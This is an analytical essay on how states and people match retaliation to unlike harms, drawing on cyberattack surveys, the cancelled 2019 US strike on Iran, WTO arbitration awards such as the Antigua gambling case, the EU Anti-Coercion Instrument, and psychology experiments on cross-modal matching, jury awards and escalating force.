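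One explanation is that people regard cyberattacks as different in kind from physical ones, whatever the damage. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested this in a survey experiment, which they published in full in 2019. *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (Schneider 2018) describes its nine scenarios of an attack on an American power plant. The attack was cyber, conventional or nuclear, and it caused economic damage, loss of life or nuclear fallout. Kreps and Schneider asked almost 1,100 Americans, recruited through an online labour market, what retaliation they would support. When the attack killed thousands, 42 percent were willing to retaliate with air strikes if it was a cyberattack, 55 percent if it was conventional and 62 percent if it was nuclear, according to the researchers' account in Good Authority, a political science site. The means of attack therefore mattered even when the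 deaths were comparable, but not overwhelmingly, since support after the cyberattack was still about three-quarters of support after the conventional one.

*Responding to Uncertainty*, a later study of public support for retaliation, calls the reason for this gap unclear and notes that cyber and conventional terrorism produce similar psychological responses. Kreps and Schneider suggest that their respondents may have found a deadly cyberattack hard to imagine, or may have doubted that anyone could identify the culprit. They also point out that deaths from a failed power grid would come days later, without visible explosions. The delay and the lack of explosions are arguably differences in effect, so respondents who read about the same death toll may still have pictured different events.

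Effects also matter to the public. Kreps and Das, in *Warring from the virtual to the real*, found that support for air strikes rises dramatically when a cyberattack kills Americans. In an experiment by Leal and Musgrave, described in The World's *Ladder Theory Part II* (2022), people chose harsher retaliation as the harm grew, though not linearly. Billions of dollars of economic damage drew the same retaliation as several deaths. These studies put respondents on the side that was attacked, so they are less help in judging how the original attacker would see a response that moves from computers to bombs, as in the stock exchange case.

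Farrell and Glaser doubt that there is a general line between cyber and conventional attacks. If hackers disabled an important military system, as Israel reportedly did to a Syrian radar during an air raid, they suspect that bombing a military system of similar importance would not look like escalation, or would at worst look ambiguous. They propose several narrower lines that might explain the difference:

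- between physical and non-physical damage
- between damage that everyone can see and damage that is hard to observe
- between military and civilian targets
- between attacks that kill and attacks that do not
- between permanent damage and temporary disruption

Nearly all of these are distinctions between effects, so the stock exchange example may count more against converting every effect into dollars than against comparing effects at all. A government could compare deaths with deaths and physical damage with physical damage, without converting one into the other. That would avoid the mistake of bombing a business district in retaliation for lost trading. But the approach would lose most of its appeal, because a response in another domain often has no effects of the same kind as the attack.

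Farrell and Glaser admit that they rely on intuition, and that intuitions may differ between states. Governments also have an interest in which lines others accept. Schneider notes that American strategy needs two thresholds. The United States wants to disrupt foreign hackers without provoking violent retaliation, which is easier if everyone regards hacking as a lesser kind of act. It also wants adversaries to fear severe punishment for a cyberattack on vital infrastructure, which requires them to believe that Washington judges attacks by their effects. Without some limits, the United States would be asking others to judge its attacks by the weapon used while it judged theirs by effect. Schneider suggests reserving the higher threshold for violent effects and attacks on nuclear capabilities, and limiting the tolerated activity to operations against other states' cyber forces.

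Schneider argued in Good Authority's *Are cyber operations a U.S. retaliatory option* (2019) that being hard to see and attribute makes cyber operations less escalatory but also makes them weaker deterrents. A retaliatory hack could therefore do as much damage as the original attack and still seem weak to the other side.

### The drone and the cancelled strike

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, an RQ-4 Global Hawk, near the Strait of Hormuz. American forces prepared to hit three sites in Iran that night. The New York Times reported that the targets included radar and missile batteries. President Trump asked how many people would die and was told about 150. He then stopped the strike as "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone", according to DW's *Trump called off Iran strikes over potential death toll* (2019).

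| Measure | Iran's act | Planned American strike | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Surface-to-air missile | Conventional air or missile strike | Yes, broadly |
| Target | One military aircraft | Three sites, reportedly air defences | Yes in kind, no in number |
| Deaths | 0 | About 150 | No |
| Money (illustration) | $110 million to $220 million | About $1.6 billion for the deaths alone | No, 7 to 15 times too large |

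An adviser who compared weapons and targets could have defended the strike. Both sides would have used conventional weapons against military equipment, and air-defence batteries are used to shoot down drones. The strike would have hit three places instead of one, and on Iranian soil, but it would not have been an unusual kind of response.

Comparing deaths leads to the opposite conclusion. Iran had killed nobody, so a strike that killed even one person, let alone 150, would have been unequal on this measure.

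Comparing the two in money requires a dollar value for a life. American agencies use the value of a statistical life to decide how much to spend on safety. Economists derive it from what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their own risk of death. The Department of Transportation's figure for 2019 was $10.9 million, which comes to $1.635 billion for 150 deaths. Press reports put the drone's cost at between about $110 million and about $220 million, with the higher figure including development. The $1.635 billion is only an illustration, because it leaves out the value of the sites and the agency's figure was not designed for deaths that a government causes on purpose.

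At $10.9 million each, 10 to 20 deaths would equal the cost of the drone, so a strike that killed 15 Iranians would have matched in money but not at all in deaths. Economists often adjust the value of a statistical life to a country's income. If the figure for Iran were a tenth of the American one, the original 150 deaths would come to about $164 million, well within the range of prices for the drone. The cancelled strike would then have been a match in money, purely because Iranians are poorer than Americans.

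The principle at stake depended on where the drone had been. Iran said it had entered Iranian airspace, in which case there was no wrong to answer. An American general said it was 34 kilometres from the coast, which would put it outside Iran's territorial airspace, which extends about 22 kilometres. On that account, the issue was the freedom to fly over international waters, and the United States might have answered by flying another drone along the same route.

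Both governments gave great weight to whether anyone was aboard the aircraft. Trump told reporters that it made a "big, big difference" that the drone was unmanned, according to MPR News' *Trump says he called off strike on Iran*. An Iranian commander said his forces could also have shot down a nearby American P-8 patrol aircraft with 35 people aboard, but spared it because they only meant to send a warning. (The US Navy says a P-8 normally carries nine.) The two sides had not publicly agreed on this distinction beforehand.

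Trump's explanation may be incomplete. Lemire, Mascaro and Riechmann (2019), in *'How Many People Will Be Killed?'*, report that congressional leaders had warned him about escalation and that the television host Tucker Carlson had privately argued against a war. Trump also suspected that the shooting was a mistake by somebody "loose and stupid". He may have wanted a good reason not to strike and found it in the expected death toll.

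The United States did retaliate that day, with a cyber operation. *With Trump's Approval, Pentagon Launched Cyber Strikes Against Iran* (Nakashima, 2019) reported that it had disabled computers that controlled Iranian rocket and missile launches. Two months later, officials told the press that the operation had instead wiped out a database that Iran's Revolutionary Guard used to choose which oil tankers to attack, and one senior official denied that air-defence or missile systems had been targets. *U.S. Military Carried Out Secret Cyber Strike on Iran* (Nakashima and Sonne, 2019) also named the tanker database. Iranian officials said the attack had failed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Attack on Iranian computer systems* (2019).

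The White House reportedly considered the operation a proportional response to the loss of the drone, though the weapons were plainly different. The financial losses can't be compared without a price for the database. The United States also gave up access to an Iranian network that had been supplying intelligence, and some American officials doubted that the operation was worth that loss. The duration of the damage differed too, since the drone was gone for good and the planners had meant the disruption to be temporary, although in late August Iran was still trying to recover the data and restart some systems.

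The two acts caused the same number of deaths, as far as anyone has reported, which is probably why people called the operation proportionate. Valeriano and Jensen also called it that in Good Authority's *How cyber operations can help manage crisis escalation with Iran*, when they believed it had hit missile sites and military command systems. The White House reportedly made the same judgement about an operation against the tanker database. Since the targets were quite different, the choice of target can't have affected the judgement much. Senator Jim Risch had used the word in much the same way after the cancelled strike, when he predicted "something more proportional" and guessed that it would not involve physical force.

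The timing complicates even this, because Nakashima's sources said the cyber strikes had been in preparation for weeks if not months. They also said the Pentagon proposed launching them after the attacks on two tankers the week before, which Washington blamed on Iran. Wiping out a database for targeting tankers closely matches those attacks by target. It also had a practical purpose, and officials said in August that they had seen no significant covert attacks on tankers since. The database is much harder to connect to the drone.

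## Putting a number on unlike harms: what trade arbitration shows

Washington could retaliate for the drone without putting a price on the tanker database, but a government that wants to retaliate in the World Trade Organization (WTO) has to name a sum of money. If the other side objects, neutral arbitrators set the sum.

Trade arbitrators put a figure on harm only after a government has lost a case and missed its deadline for complying. The winner may then ask to "suspend concessions", which means withdrawing trade benefits it had promised the loser, for instance by raising tariffs. Article 22.4 of the WTO's dispute rules says that the level of suspension must be "equivalent" to the harm done to the winner's trade rights. Retaliation is meant to push the loser into complying, but arbitrators have refused to allow more than the harm done, even if that would increase the pressure. Nobody can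 appeal against the figure they set.

The arbitrators usually estimate how much the winner would have exported if the loser had complied (the counterfactual), then subtract what it actually exported. The difference, as an annual sum, becomes the cap on retaliation. If the winner wants to retaliate in a different part of trade from the one where it was injured, the arbitrators also check that it had good reason to.

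### A claim of $3.4 billion and an answer of $0.5 million

Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country of about 80,000 people, licensed online betting companies whose customers were mostly American. American criminal law forbids most remote betting. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body held that this ban broke an American commitment to open the market for recreational services, which the United States said it had never meant to include gambling. The Appellate Body accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public morals, but the American defence failed because a separate law on horse racing seemed to let American companies take remote bets that foreign companies could not, and the United States had not shown otherwise.

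The deadline for fixing this passed in April 2006, and Antigua, whose whole economy produced about $900 million a year, asked to impose $3.443 billion a year in retaliation. American lawyers replied in the US Trade Representative's *Oral Statement of the United States* (2007) that Antigua was losing roughly $0.5 million a year and certainly no more than about $3 million. Antigua's figure was nearly 6,900 times the lower American one.

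*United States* (2007), the WTO arbitrators' decision, sets out how Antigua reached its total. A private gambling consultancy supplied estimates of online betting revenue. Antigua assumed that without the American measures it would have kept the 21 per cent of the world market it held in 2003. It then multiplied the lost revenue by 1.41, a factor borrowed from tourism in Barbados, to allow for knock-on effects in the local economy. Two other models using the same consultancy's data gave $2.4 billion and $1.6 billion.

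The Americans began with $47 million, the official figure for Antigua's 2001 service exports, excluding travel and transport. They took 7 per cent of it to represent horse racing, which left $3.3 million. Antigua's own data showed its share of the world market falling from 50 per cent to 7 per cent, so they reduced the $3.3 million by the same proportion.

Four differences account for the gap. The last column gives the factor that each contributes, and the factors multiply to about 7,000. (Antigua's largest model started from a market share instead of its 2001 revenue, so this is a way of dividing up the gap and does not follow Antigua's own steps.)

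| Assumption | Antigua | United States | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting revenue in 2001 | $2,392 million, from the consultancy | At most $47 million, from official statistics | 51 |
| What the United States would have had to allow | All remote betting | Horse racing only | 14 |
| Cause of Antigua's shrinking market share | American measures | Competition | 7 |
| Market growth, knock-on effects and discounting | Included | Left out | 1.4 |

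Neither starting figure was reliable. The USTR pointed out that, by Antigua's own account, its betting revenue had risen by almost $1.2 billion in 2000, which should have added about $480 million to the rest of the economy. Official statistics showed the economy growing by only $13 million that year. But the regional central bank, which compiles those statistics, confirmed that its figures for Antigua's economy left out the licensed betting companies, and the International Monetary Fund could find no sign of gambling in the export figures either. The $47 million ceiling therefore probably covered everything except the trade in dispute.

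### How the arbitrators reached $21 million

The three arbitrators wrote that they were "on shaky grounds solidly laid by the parties". They rejected both calculations and made their own.

The three arbitrators disagreed over which counterfactual to use. They agreed that it had to be a reasonable way for the United States to comply, but not necessarily the most likely one. Two of them thought it unreasonable to assume that a government which had defended its betting ban on moral grounds throughout the case would open the whole market. They assumed that it would have removed the one fault the Appellate Body had found, by letting foreign companies take bets on horses. The third arbitrator dissented, because the United States itself admitted that opening the whole market would have complied, and in the dissenter's view an injured state may choose the reasonable counterfactual that gives it the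 larger claim.

Both governments also accepted that the United States could have complied by banning all remote betting, including on horse racing. Measured against such a ban, Antigua's loss would have been zero, because it would have had no American market to lose. Neither side proposed this as the counterfactual, so the arbitrators set it aside. Depending on which lawful policy was used for comparison, Antigua's loss could have been anything from zero to whatever an open market would have brought.

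The arbitrators used the consultancy's data for revenue after all, taking it from a newer edition that put 2001 revenue at $1,630 million, about a third lower than the earlier edition had. They assumed that 80 per cent of it came from American customers. As a check, they made a second estimate from the number of workers in Antigua's betting industry and the revenue per employee at publicly listed betting companies.

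| Step | From revenue data | From employment |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly fall in American revenue since 2001 | $304 million | $196 million |
| After removing business lost to regional competitors | $164 million | $128 million |
| Horse racing only, at 11 per cent | $18 million | $14 million |
| After allowing for 5 per cent yearly growth in demand | $23 million | $18 million |

They averaged the last two figures and rounded up to $21 million a year.

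The two columns share the lower steps, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The 11 per cent is horse racing's share of all gambling worldwide, online and offline. The arbitrators thought 7 per cent, its share of offline gambling in the United States, was about equally good, and using it would have produced an award of roughly $13 million. If the dissenter had persuaded one colleague, the horse racing step would have dropped out, leaving about $146 million before any allowance for growth. The dissenter acknowledged that even this might have been too high, since American companies would have entered a fully open market and competed with Antigua's.

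### From betting to copyright

Under WTO rules, an injured state should first retaliate in the same sector, then in another sector under the same agreement. It may retaliate under a different agreement only if the closer options are not "practicable or effective" and the circumstances are serious enough. This order resembles the International Law Commission's preference for responding on a related obligation, but the WTO also requires the state to explain why it moved to another sector or agreement.

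Antigua wanted to stop protecting American copyrights, patents and trademarks. The United States objected that Antigua could retaliate within services instead. Antigua did buy enough American services to do so, about $100 million a year, or nearly five times the award. But most of its imported services were transport, travel and insurance, on which a small island with a tourist economy depends. Restricting them would have raised prices for Antiguans and had little effect on the United States. Antigua told the arbitrators that even ending all trade between the two countries would affect less than 0.02 per cent of American exports.

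The arbitrators asked only whether Antigua could plausibly have concluded that retaliation in services would not be "effective", meaning strong enough to induce compliance, and they found that it could have. Antigua could therefore choose where to retaliate based on what would hurt, although the amount of retaliation still depended on what it had lost.

The arbitrators had valued Antigua's injury at $21 million, but nobody had said how much copying would add up to that sum. Suppose Antiguans copy an American film that costs $15 in the shops, and for which a local distributor would have paid a licence fee of $1 a copy. The award covers 1.4 million copies at the shop price and 21 million at the licence fee. If the buyers would never have paid for the film, the studio has arguably lost nothing and the copying could go on indefinitely. The United States asked Antigua to explain how it would keep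 count. Antigua refused, and the WTO arbitrators said they regretted this but that their mandate did not let them examine the kind of obligation Antigua chose to suspend. If the United States thought Antigua had taken too much, it could bring another case.

### Equal numbers, unequal harms

In *The Myth of 'Rebalancing' Retaliation in WTO Dispute Settlement Practice*, published a year before Antigua made its claim, Spamann (2006) reviewed every earlier award and concluded that the results were arbitrary.

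Part of the objection is that lost trade is a poor measure of harm. A company that loses $100 million of sales may lose $5 million of profit or $40 million, depending on its costs. Blocking $100 million of imports in return does not restore the company's profit, and it makes customers in the retaliating country pay more. Both countries can end up worse off by different amounts even when the arbitrators' two figures match. The treaty does not specify what "equivalent" refers to, and Spamann found that the first arbitrators to choose lost trade gave no real argument for it. Most later arbitrators simply followed them.

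Even if lost trade is the right measure, the arbitrators apply it only to the injury and not to the retaliation. Spamann imagines an unlawful 5 per cent tariff on $10 billion of trade, which reduces that trade by $1 billion and collects $450 million on the rest. The injured country may choose $1 billion of imports and block them with a prohibitive tariff, rather than put a 5 per cent tariff on $10 billion of trade coming the other way. The arbitrators count only the trade that disappeared as injury, leaving out the $450 million that exporters go on paying, but they count all the trade that the retaliation covers. On this account, WTO retaliation is too small whenever the original measure reduced trade without stopping it.

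Arbitrators have also added unlike things together. When Ecuador won a case over European restrictions on bananas, they added lost profits on import licences to lost turnover in the banana trade. In another case, the United States gave the proceeds of certain import duties to the American companies that had asked for the duties. The arbitrators had to estimate how much of this money the companies would spend on cutting their prices. The United States mentioned 25 per cent as a possible figure and the complaining countries insisted on 100 per cent, so the arbitrators used the midpoint, 62.5 per cent. Spamann thinks the true effect on trade was close to zero, because a company that receives a gift has little reason to pass it on to its customers.

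The decision that Spamann rates most highly concerned an American law that let many bars and shops play broadcast music without paying. The arbitrators counted the royalties that European copyright owners would actually have collected, minus the costs of collection, rather than lost trade. They arrived at about 1.2 million, whereas Europe had asked for 25.5 million.

### Did the arbitrators split the difference?

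Spamann suggests that the arbitrators' long calculations were a cover for averaging the two sides' figures. In a dispute over hormone-treated beef, the United States claimed $202 million and Europe conceded $53.3 million. The award was $116.8 million, close to the midpoint of $127.7 million. The dispute over Brazil's aircraft subsidies fits even better, if one assumes that Brazil offered nothing. Canada claimed 700 million Canadian dollars, half of which is 350 million, and the award was 344.2 million.

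The pattern is looser than these two cases suggest. Spamann counts the award to the United States in the banana dispute as close to the average, though it was $191.4 million against a midpoint of $260 million. The music case and a dispute over American export subsidies, in which Europe received the full $4.043 billion it requested, do not fit the pattern. In several of the cases that do fit, the losing side offered zero or Spamann assumed that it had, so those cases show only that the winner got somewhat less than half of its claim.

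The Antigua case came afterwards, so it is a fair test of the conjecture that arbitrators split the difference. The midpoint between $3.443 billion and $0.5 million is about $1.72 billion. The arbitrators awarded $21 million, about one eightieth of that, so the conjecture fails badly. If they had split the difference, every extra dollar Antigua claimed would have added fifty cents to its award.

The published steps explain the award well enough, though in proportional terms it looks like a compromise, at 42 times the American figure and about a 164th of the Antiguan one. The arbitrators took the data source from Antigua and the counterfactual from the United States, and worked out the rest themselves. Spamann may still be right that they averaged an awkward input, as with the 62.5 per cent.

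Later awards have also fallen well short of half the claim. South Korea asked for $711 million over unlawful American duties on washing machines, and the arbitrators allowed about $74 million. The two sides disagreed about when to measure the market. Korea used its market share from just before the duties, an approach that attributed every later change in the market to them. The United States used sales in a year when the duties had already been in force for some time. That method can produce the lowest estimates for the most damaging duties, because if duties have driven a competitor out completely, there are almost no sales left to count.

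### Cotton and making the injured side whole

Brazil's case against American cotton subsidies raised the same problem under a looser rule. For subsidies that the WTO prohibits outright, retaliation has to be "appropriate" instead of "equivalent", and arbitrators had previously allowed the injured country to retaliate up to the full value of the subsidy. Grossman and Sykes (2011), in *'Optimal' Retaliation in the WTO*, describe how Brazil asked for more. It sought $1.12 billion over American guarantees that made export credit cheaper, adding the value of the subsidy to the extra exports that the guarantees had produced around the world.

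The arbitrators accepted that such a subsidy harms competitors in two ways, by taking some of their sales and by lowering the price of what they still sell. They used the extra American exports to approximate the lost sales and the value of the subsidy to approximate the effect of lower prices. They then reduced the total to Brazil's part, based on its share of the relevant export markets, which came to $147.4 million for 2006. Without that reduction, every country that sold competing goods could have retaliated for the whole world's losses. The same could happen after an attack on an alliance if each member retaliated for all of the damage.

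Grossman and Sykes don't object to this on legal grounds, because the treaty's wording is too vague to settle much. As economists, they ask how much retaliation would make the injured country as well off as it was before the violation, which gives "equivalent" a definite meaning.

The standard is also demanding because retaliation often leaves the retaliator poorer. A tariff can benefit the country that imposes it if that country buys so much that foreign sellers lower their prices to keep selling there. Antigua is far too small for that, but if it suspended copyright, Antiguans would get films and software without paying for them. If the aim is to compensate the injured country, a small country may only be able to achieve it by retaliating in another sector.

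Military retaliation can't normally meet this standard. A state that bombs radar stations because hackers closed its port recovers none of its losses, whatever the radars cost. The bombing makes the original attacker poorer too, which may deter the next attack, but deterrence is a different purpose and requires a different calculation.

### Taking the method to a closed port

The counterfactual is the part of trade arbitration that a defence ministry could most usefully borrow. An arbitrator assessing the hacked port's $300 million loss would ask what would have happened without the hack. Suppose $120 million of the total was for cargo that arrived a few days late but still sold at full price, and another port in the same country handled a further $80 million of the business. The country's net loss would then be $100 million, and matching it would take two $50 million radar stations instead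 of six.

Officials could also estimate the loss a second time from separate evidence, as the arbitrators did with the employment figures. If they wrote out each side's assumptions, as in the Antigua table, they would at least see whether they disagree with the attacker about the damage or about what the attacker was entitled to do.

Other parts of the method depend on conditions that a military crisis lacks. The WTO allows retaliation only while a violation continues, and it compares one annual sum with another. Brazil asked to retaliate for $350 million of cotton payments that the United States had made after its deadline and then discontinued. The arbitrators refused because the programme no longer existed. Under that rule, a four-day closure that had ended would justify no retaliation.

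Trade arbitrators also compare trade with trade, or at worst with copyright, and both have at least some market prices. Deaths have no market price, and the drone case showed how much a money value for them depends on whose income is used. Evidence is another problem. Governments before the WTO must disclose what they know, but the arbitrators still had to rely on a consultancy whose estimate for a single year had changed by a third between May and October. A hacked state may want to hide how much damage it suffered, and the attacker will not confirm that it was responsible.

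### When there is no arbitrator

Since late 2019 the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases, so a government that loses can often block the result by appealing. Many trade disputes now have no route to a binding figure for the harm. Even when the system worked, it was slow. Antigua waited more than four years after opening its case for arbitrators to value its injury.

The European Union's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, lets the EU act without waiting for a WTO ruling. This regulation applies when a foreign government uses or threatens trade or investment measures to force a policy choice on the EU or one of its members. If enough member governments agree that this is coercion and talks fail, the EU can respond with tariffs or with restrictions on services, investment, public contracts or intellectual property. The regulation limits the size of the response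 in almost the same words as the general law of countermeasures, including the reference to the rights in question, and no outside arbitrator has to approve the amount beforehand.

In January 2026 the EU came close to having to apply it. On 17 January President Trump announced tariffs on eight European countries that opposed an American takeover of Greenland, an autonomous territory of Denmark. The tariffs would start at 10 per cent on 1 February, rise to 25 per cent in June, and last until there was a deal for the United States to buy the island. President Macron of France called for the EU to use the instrument, but other governments wanted to negotiate first.

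A commensurate response would have been very hard to calculate. On the day of the announcement no trade had been lost, so a WTO arbitrator's method would have given zero. The regulation covers threats as well as tariffs in force, but it gives no method for measuring the injury a threat causes. If officials had instead given most weight to the rights in question, they would have been comparing trade restrictions with Denmark's sovereignty over Greenland, and it is difficult to see what upper limit that comparison would set.

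The EU's most readily available response was a list of retaliatory tariffs on €93 billion of American goods, which it had drawn up in 2025 during an earlier tariff dispute and then suspended. Governments had already argued over the list's contents, but its size had nothing to do with Greenland. The €93 billion was also the value of the goods the tariffs would cover, not the trade they would stop, so comparing it with European losses would have repeated the mismatch that Spamann found in the WTO's awards. Trump withdrew the threat on 21 January, before the EU had to settle on a figure.

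## How people match unlike harms by feel, and why the injured side sees more

Few leaders calculate a matching response. President Trump apparently didn't before he called off the 2019 strike on Iran as disproportionate. Psychologists have studied this kind of intuitive judgement since the mid-twentieth century, starting with lights and noises.

### Setting a light to equal a noise

The American psychologist S. S. Stevens had people adjust a light until it seemed as intense as a noise, or the noise until it seemed as intense as the light. People can do this task, called cross-modality matching, even though brightness and loudness have no common unit, and their settings follow a regular pattern.

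Stevens explained the pattern by proposing that a sensation grows as a power of the physical intensity that causes it. Leaving out constants, suppose a noise of intensity *N* feels as strong as *N*^*a*, and a light of intensity *L* feels as strong as *L*^*b*. A person who makes the two feel equal has set *L*^*b* = *N*^*a*, so *L* = *N*^(*a*/*b*). For light and noise both powers are about one third, so a tenfold increase in one matches roughly a tenfold increase in the other. Electric shock has a much higher power, so a small rise in current can match a large rise in noise.

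Psychologists later applied the method to crime. When people rated 22 crimes and the legal punishments for them at the time, their ratings of both seriousness and severity grew with the square root of the prison term. A sentence therefore had to be four times as long to seem twice as severe.

The formula *r* × *h* treats the exchange rate *r* as fixed, but matching by feel can produce a rate that changes with the size of the attack. Suppose the felt seriousness of a port closure grows with the square root of the money lost, while the felt severity of a strike grows in direct proportion to the number of radar stations destroyed. Suppose also that destroying two stations seems right for a $100 million closure. A $400 million closure would then feel only twice as serious, so destroying four stations would seem to match it, whereas a fixed rate would give eight. This example is invented, but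 Leal and Musgrave's respondents also chose retaliation that did not grow in proportion to the harm.

The match may also depend on which harm is given and which is chosen to equal it. *Cross-modal matching of brightness and loudness and internal references* describes a repeat of a 1965 experiment by Stevens and Lawrence Marks, designed to test a theory that people judge each intensity against a reference point of their own. That reference point may differ between the stimulus they are given and the one they adjust. If so, officials looking for an air strike equal to a given hack might settle on a different pair from officials looking for a hack equal to a given air strike.

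People find it harder to use numbers consistently. In another experiment with light and noise, in 17 of 40 tests, doubling and then tripling the intensity led to a different setting from a single sixfold adjustment.

### Agreement on the outrage, disagreement on the dollars

*Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) studies a judgement closer to retaliation. An American jury that finds a company has behaved badly enough may award punitive damages, a sum on top of compensation to punish the company and deter others. The jurors have to turn their indignation into money, usually without a set scale to guide them.

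The researchers paid 899 registered voters in Travis County, Texas, to read about customers who had sued companies over injuries. The ten basic cases came in 28 versions, which varied the size of the company and sometimes the harm. Each person judged ten cases, assuming that the victim had already won $200,000 in compensation. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was from 0 to 6, another used the same scale to rate how much punishment the company deserved, and a third named a sum in dollars.

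To see how closely juries would agree, the researchers drew 12 answers at random for each case and took the median as the jury's verdict. They then drew a fresh jury for every case and correlated the two sets of verdicts. A correlation of 1 would mean the new juries reproduced the pattern exactly, and 0 would mean the two sets had no linear relationship. The correlation was 0.87 for outrage and 0.89 for punishment, but only 0.42 for dollar amounts.

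The agreement on punishment held across social groups. Women were slightly more severe than men, but average ratings correlated at 0.96 or more between men and women, among black, white and Hispanic respondents, and across age and income groups. Yet the simulated awards for the case that people most wanted to punish ranged from $500,000 to $15 million, even without the most extreme 5 per cent.

Sunstein and colleagues blame the dollar scale, which starts at zero and has no top, whereas a rating scale from 0 to 6 has a description at each end. In loudness experiments, researchers usually supply a reference point, called a modulus, by saying that a certain noise counts as, say, 5. Without a modulus, people pick their own. One listener may call a noise 200 and a louder one 500, while another calls them 10 and 25. Both hear the louder noise as two and a half times as loud, but their numbers differ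 by a factor of 20.

Radar stations, frozen assets and days of sanctions are scales of this kind. Five advisers could agree that closing the port was a serious act and still propose anything from one station to twenty. A president who heard those proposals might think the advisers disagreed about how serious the attack was, and two governments could misread each other in the same way.

People judge more consistently when they have a reference point. Sunstein and colleagues cite work by Michael Saks and others in which mock jurors' awards for pain and suffering varied much less once the jurors had seen the average award or some examples. Sunstein and colleagues also tried converting punishment ratings into dollars with a formula based on everyone's answers. For the median case, this cut the error in estimating the whole sample's preferred award by more than half. A defence ministry could draw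 up a list of past attacks and responses before a crisis to serve as a reference point, though an adversary would not have to accept it.

But reference points can also distort judgment. In a related experiment by Hastie, Schkade and Payne, jurors awarded more when the plaintiff asked for more. The most violent option in a briefing paper might similarly push a president toward a harsher response. The jurors also gave larger awards to a plaintiff from their own community than to one from far away, perhaps because people feel a stronger urge to punish on behalf of their own group. A government deciding how to avenge its citizens is also punishing on behalf of its own group.

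People who saw only one case tended to place it near the middle of the scale, so they distinguished less between mild and serious misconduct. This effect was much smaller than the problem with dollar amounts, but it is relevant to governments, which usually face one attack at a time.

Exxon paid for the research while it was appealing against a $5 billion punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, so it had an interest in showing that juries were erratic. The researchers took sole responsibility for their conclusions, but their policy argument still deserves more suspicion than their explanation of the dollar scale, which fits earlier work on loudness and brightness. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) reported in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* that the harm to the victim and the size of the company also strongly affected the awards, so the sums were not purely random.

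### What happens when a group decides

The simulated juries never met. In *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman tested whether discussion would remove some of the wilder figures. They divided 3,048 people in Phoenix, Arizona, into 509 juries of about six, and each jury watched a video of one of 15 injury cases. The members privately chose either a punishment rating from 0 to 8 or a sum of money, then had 30 minutes to reach a unanimous verdict. They then did the same for that case on the other scale.

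Discussion made the severe verdicts more severe:

| Cases, by size of award | Average rating by individuals | Average rating by juries | Typical award by individuals | Typical award by juries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest five | 5.06 | 5.36 | $750,000 | $3,700,000 |
| Middle five | 4.41 | 4.81 | $380,000 | $800,000 |
| Lowest five | 1.84 | 1.54 | $25,000 | $30,000 |

(The typical award is the average of the five cases' medians.)

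The ratings show group polarisation, in which people who already lean one way lean further after talking to each other. Small shifts in the ratings became very large shifts in dollars. In 21 per cent of cases, the jury awarded at least as much as the highest sum any member had privately chosen.

One jury's award also remained a poor predictor of another's. The correlation between sets of juries was 0.69 for punishment ratings and 0.24 for dollar awards. Even among juries that chose the same rating, 4 out of 8, the middle 80 per cent of awards ran from $200,000 to $5 million. Schkade and colleagues attribute most of the extra spread to the higher average, because awards can't fall below zero and so spread out as they rise. They found little sign that the discussions were erratic.

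This is probably the most relevant of these experiments for a national security council. If most members arrive wanting a firm response, they may settle on a firmer one than most of them had proposed. But the mock jurors were spending an imaginary company's money and had no reason to fear its retaliation. Ministers do fear retaliation, and discussion could sometimes amplify their caution instead.

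### Two people told to press equally hard

Jurors judge a harm that one stranger has done to another, whereas each side in a conflict compares a blow it received with one it is about to give. *Two Eyes for an Eye* (Shergill, Bays and colleagues, 2003) studied a simple version of this comparison, in which two people pressed on each other's fingers.

Six pairs of people took part. Each person rested their left index finger in a moulded support, under a force sensor attached to the lever of a small motor. The motor began the exchange by pressing one person's finger with a force of 0.25 newtons, about the weight of 25 grams. That person then used their right index finger to press on their partner's left finger for three seconds. Both had been told to apply the same force they had just felt, but neither knew the other's instructions.

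The force rose in every pair, by an average of 38 per cent a turn and a total of 3.2 newtons over eight turns. Both people were trying to match the other's force, and each could have said in good faith that the other was pressing harder.

Shergill and colleagues looked for the cause by testing another 12 people individually. The motor pressed each person's left index finger, and the person then tried to reproduce the force on that same finger. People consistently used too much force when they pressed with their right index finger, but were much more accurate when they used a joystick that controlled the motor.

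The researchers concluded that the brain predicts the touch a person's own movement will produce and dampens the sensation. The joystick breaks the usual link between movement and touch, so there is little or no dampening. They estimated that people feel a force about half as strongly when they produce it themselves.

The people tested alone pressed on their own left fingers, while those in pairs pressed on somebody else's, so damping could explain the pairs' results only if it affected the finger doing the pressing. That is plausible, since earlier studies had found weaker sensation in a moving finger, but the joystick test did not show it directly.

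Valè, Tomić and colleagues (2025) note in *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability* that other researchers have replicated the individual result. They added data from 93 people to earlier results and found that the damping grows with the force. That would tend to add a steady percentage to each reply, whereas constant damping would add the same number of newtons each time. They also point out that people may misremember the original force, so the best test compares direct pressing with using a joystick or slider. Their data came from people pressing on their own fingers, so they did not retest the exchange between two people.

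The exchange illustrates how two sides can escalate while both are trying to match, but it doesn't explain why governments escalate. A president who orders an air strike doesn't feel the blow, so the brain has no sensation to damp. Sending an order down a chain of command is, if anything, more like using the joystick, so the theory, taken literally, would predict fairly accurate retaliation.

### Giving and taking

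Boaz Keysar and colleagues studied a bias that is closer to politics because it depends on what an act means. *Reciprocity Is Not Give and Take* (2008) reports experiments using a dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to divide some money. The dictator either starts with $100 and gives some to the other player, or takes some of the $100 that the other player starts with. Giving $50 and taking $50 both leave each player with $50.

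The players then swapped roles. Those who had been given money returned about as much as they had received, but those who had had money taken from them were more selfish, even when the first dictator had left them with the same sum. Keysar told Krakovsky, in *How Conflicts Escalate*, that people saw a dictator who gave them $50 as more generous than one who took $30 and left them with $70, but the takers did not realise how greedy they looked.

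This suggests that two retaliatory responses with the same monetary cost may not seem equal. An adversary loses the same amount whether a government freezes $300 million of its assets or cancels $300 million of voluntary aid, but it would probably see the freeze as taking its property and might retaliate more strongly. A government that freezes the assets might not expect this, since it chose a sum equal to its own loss.

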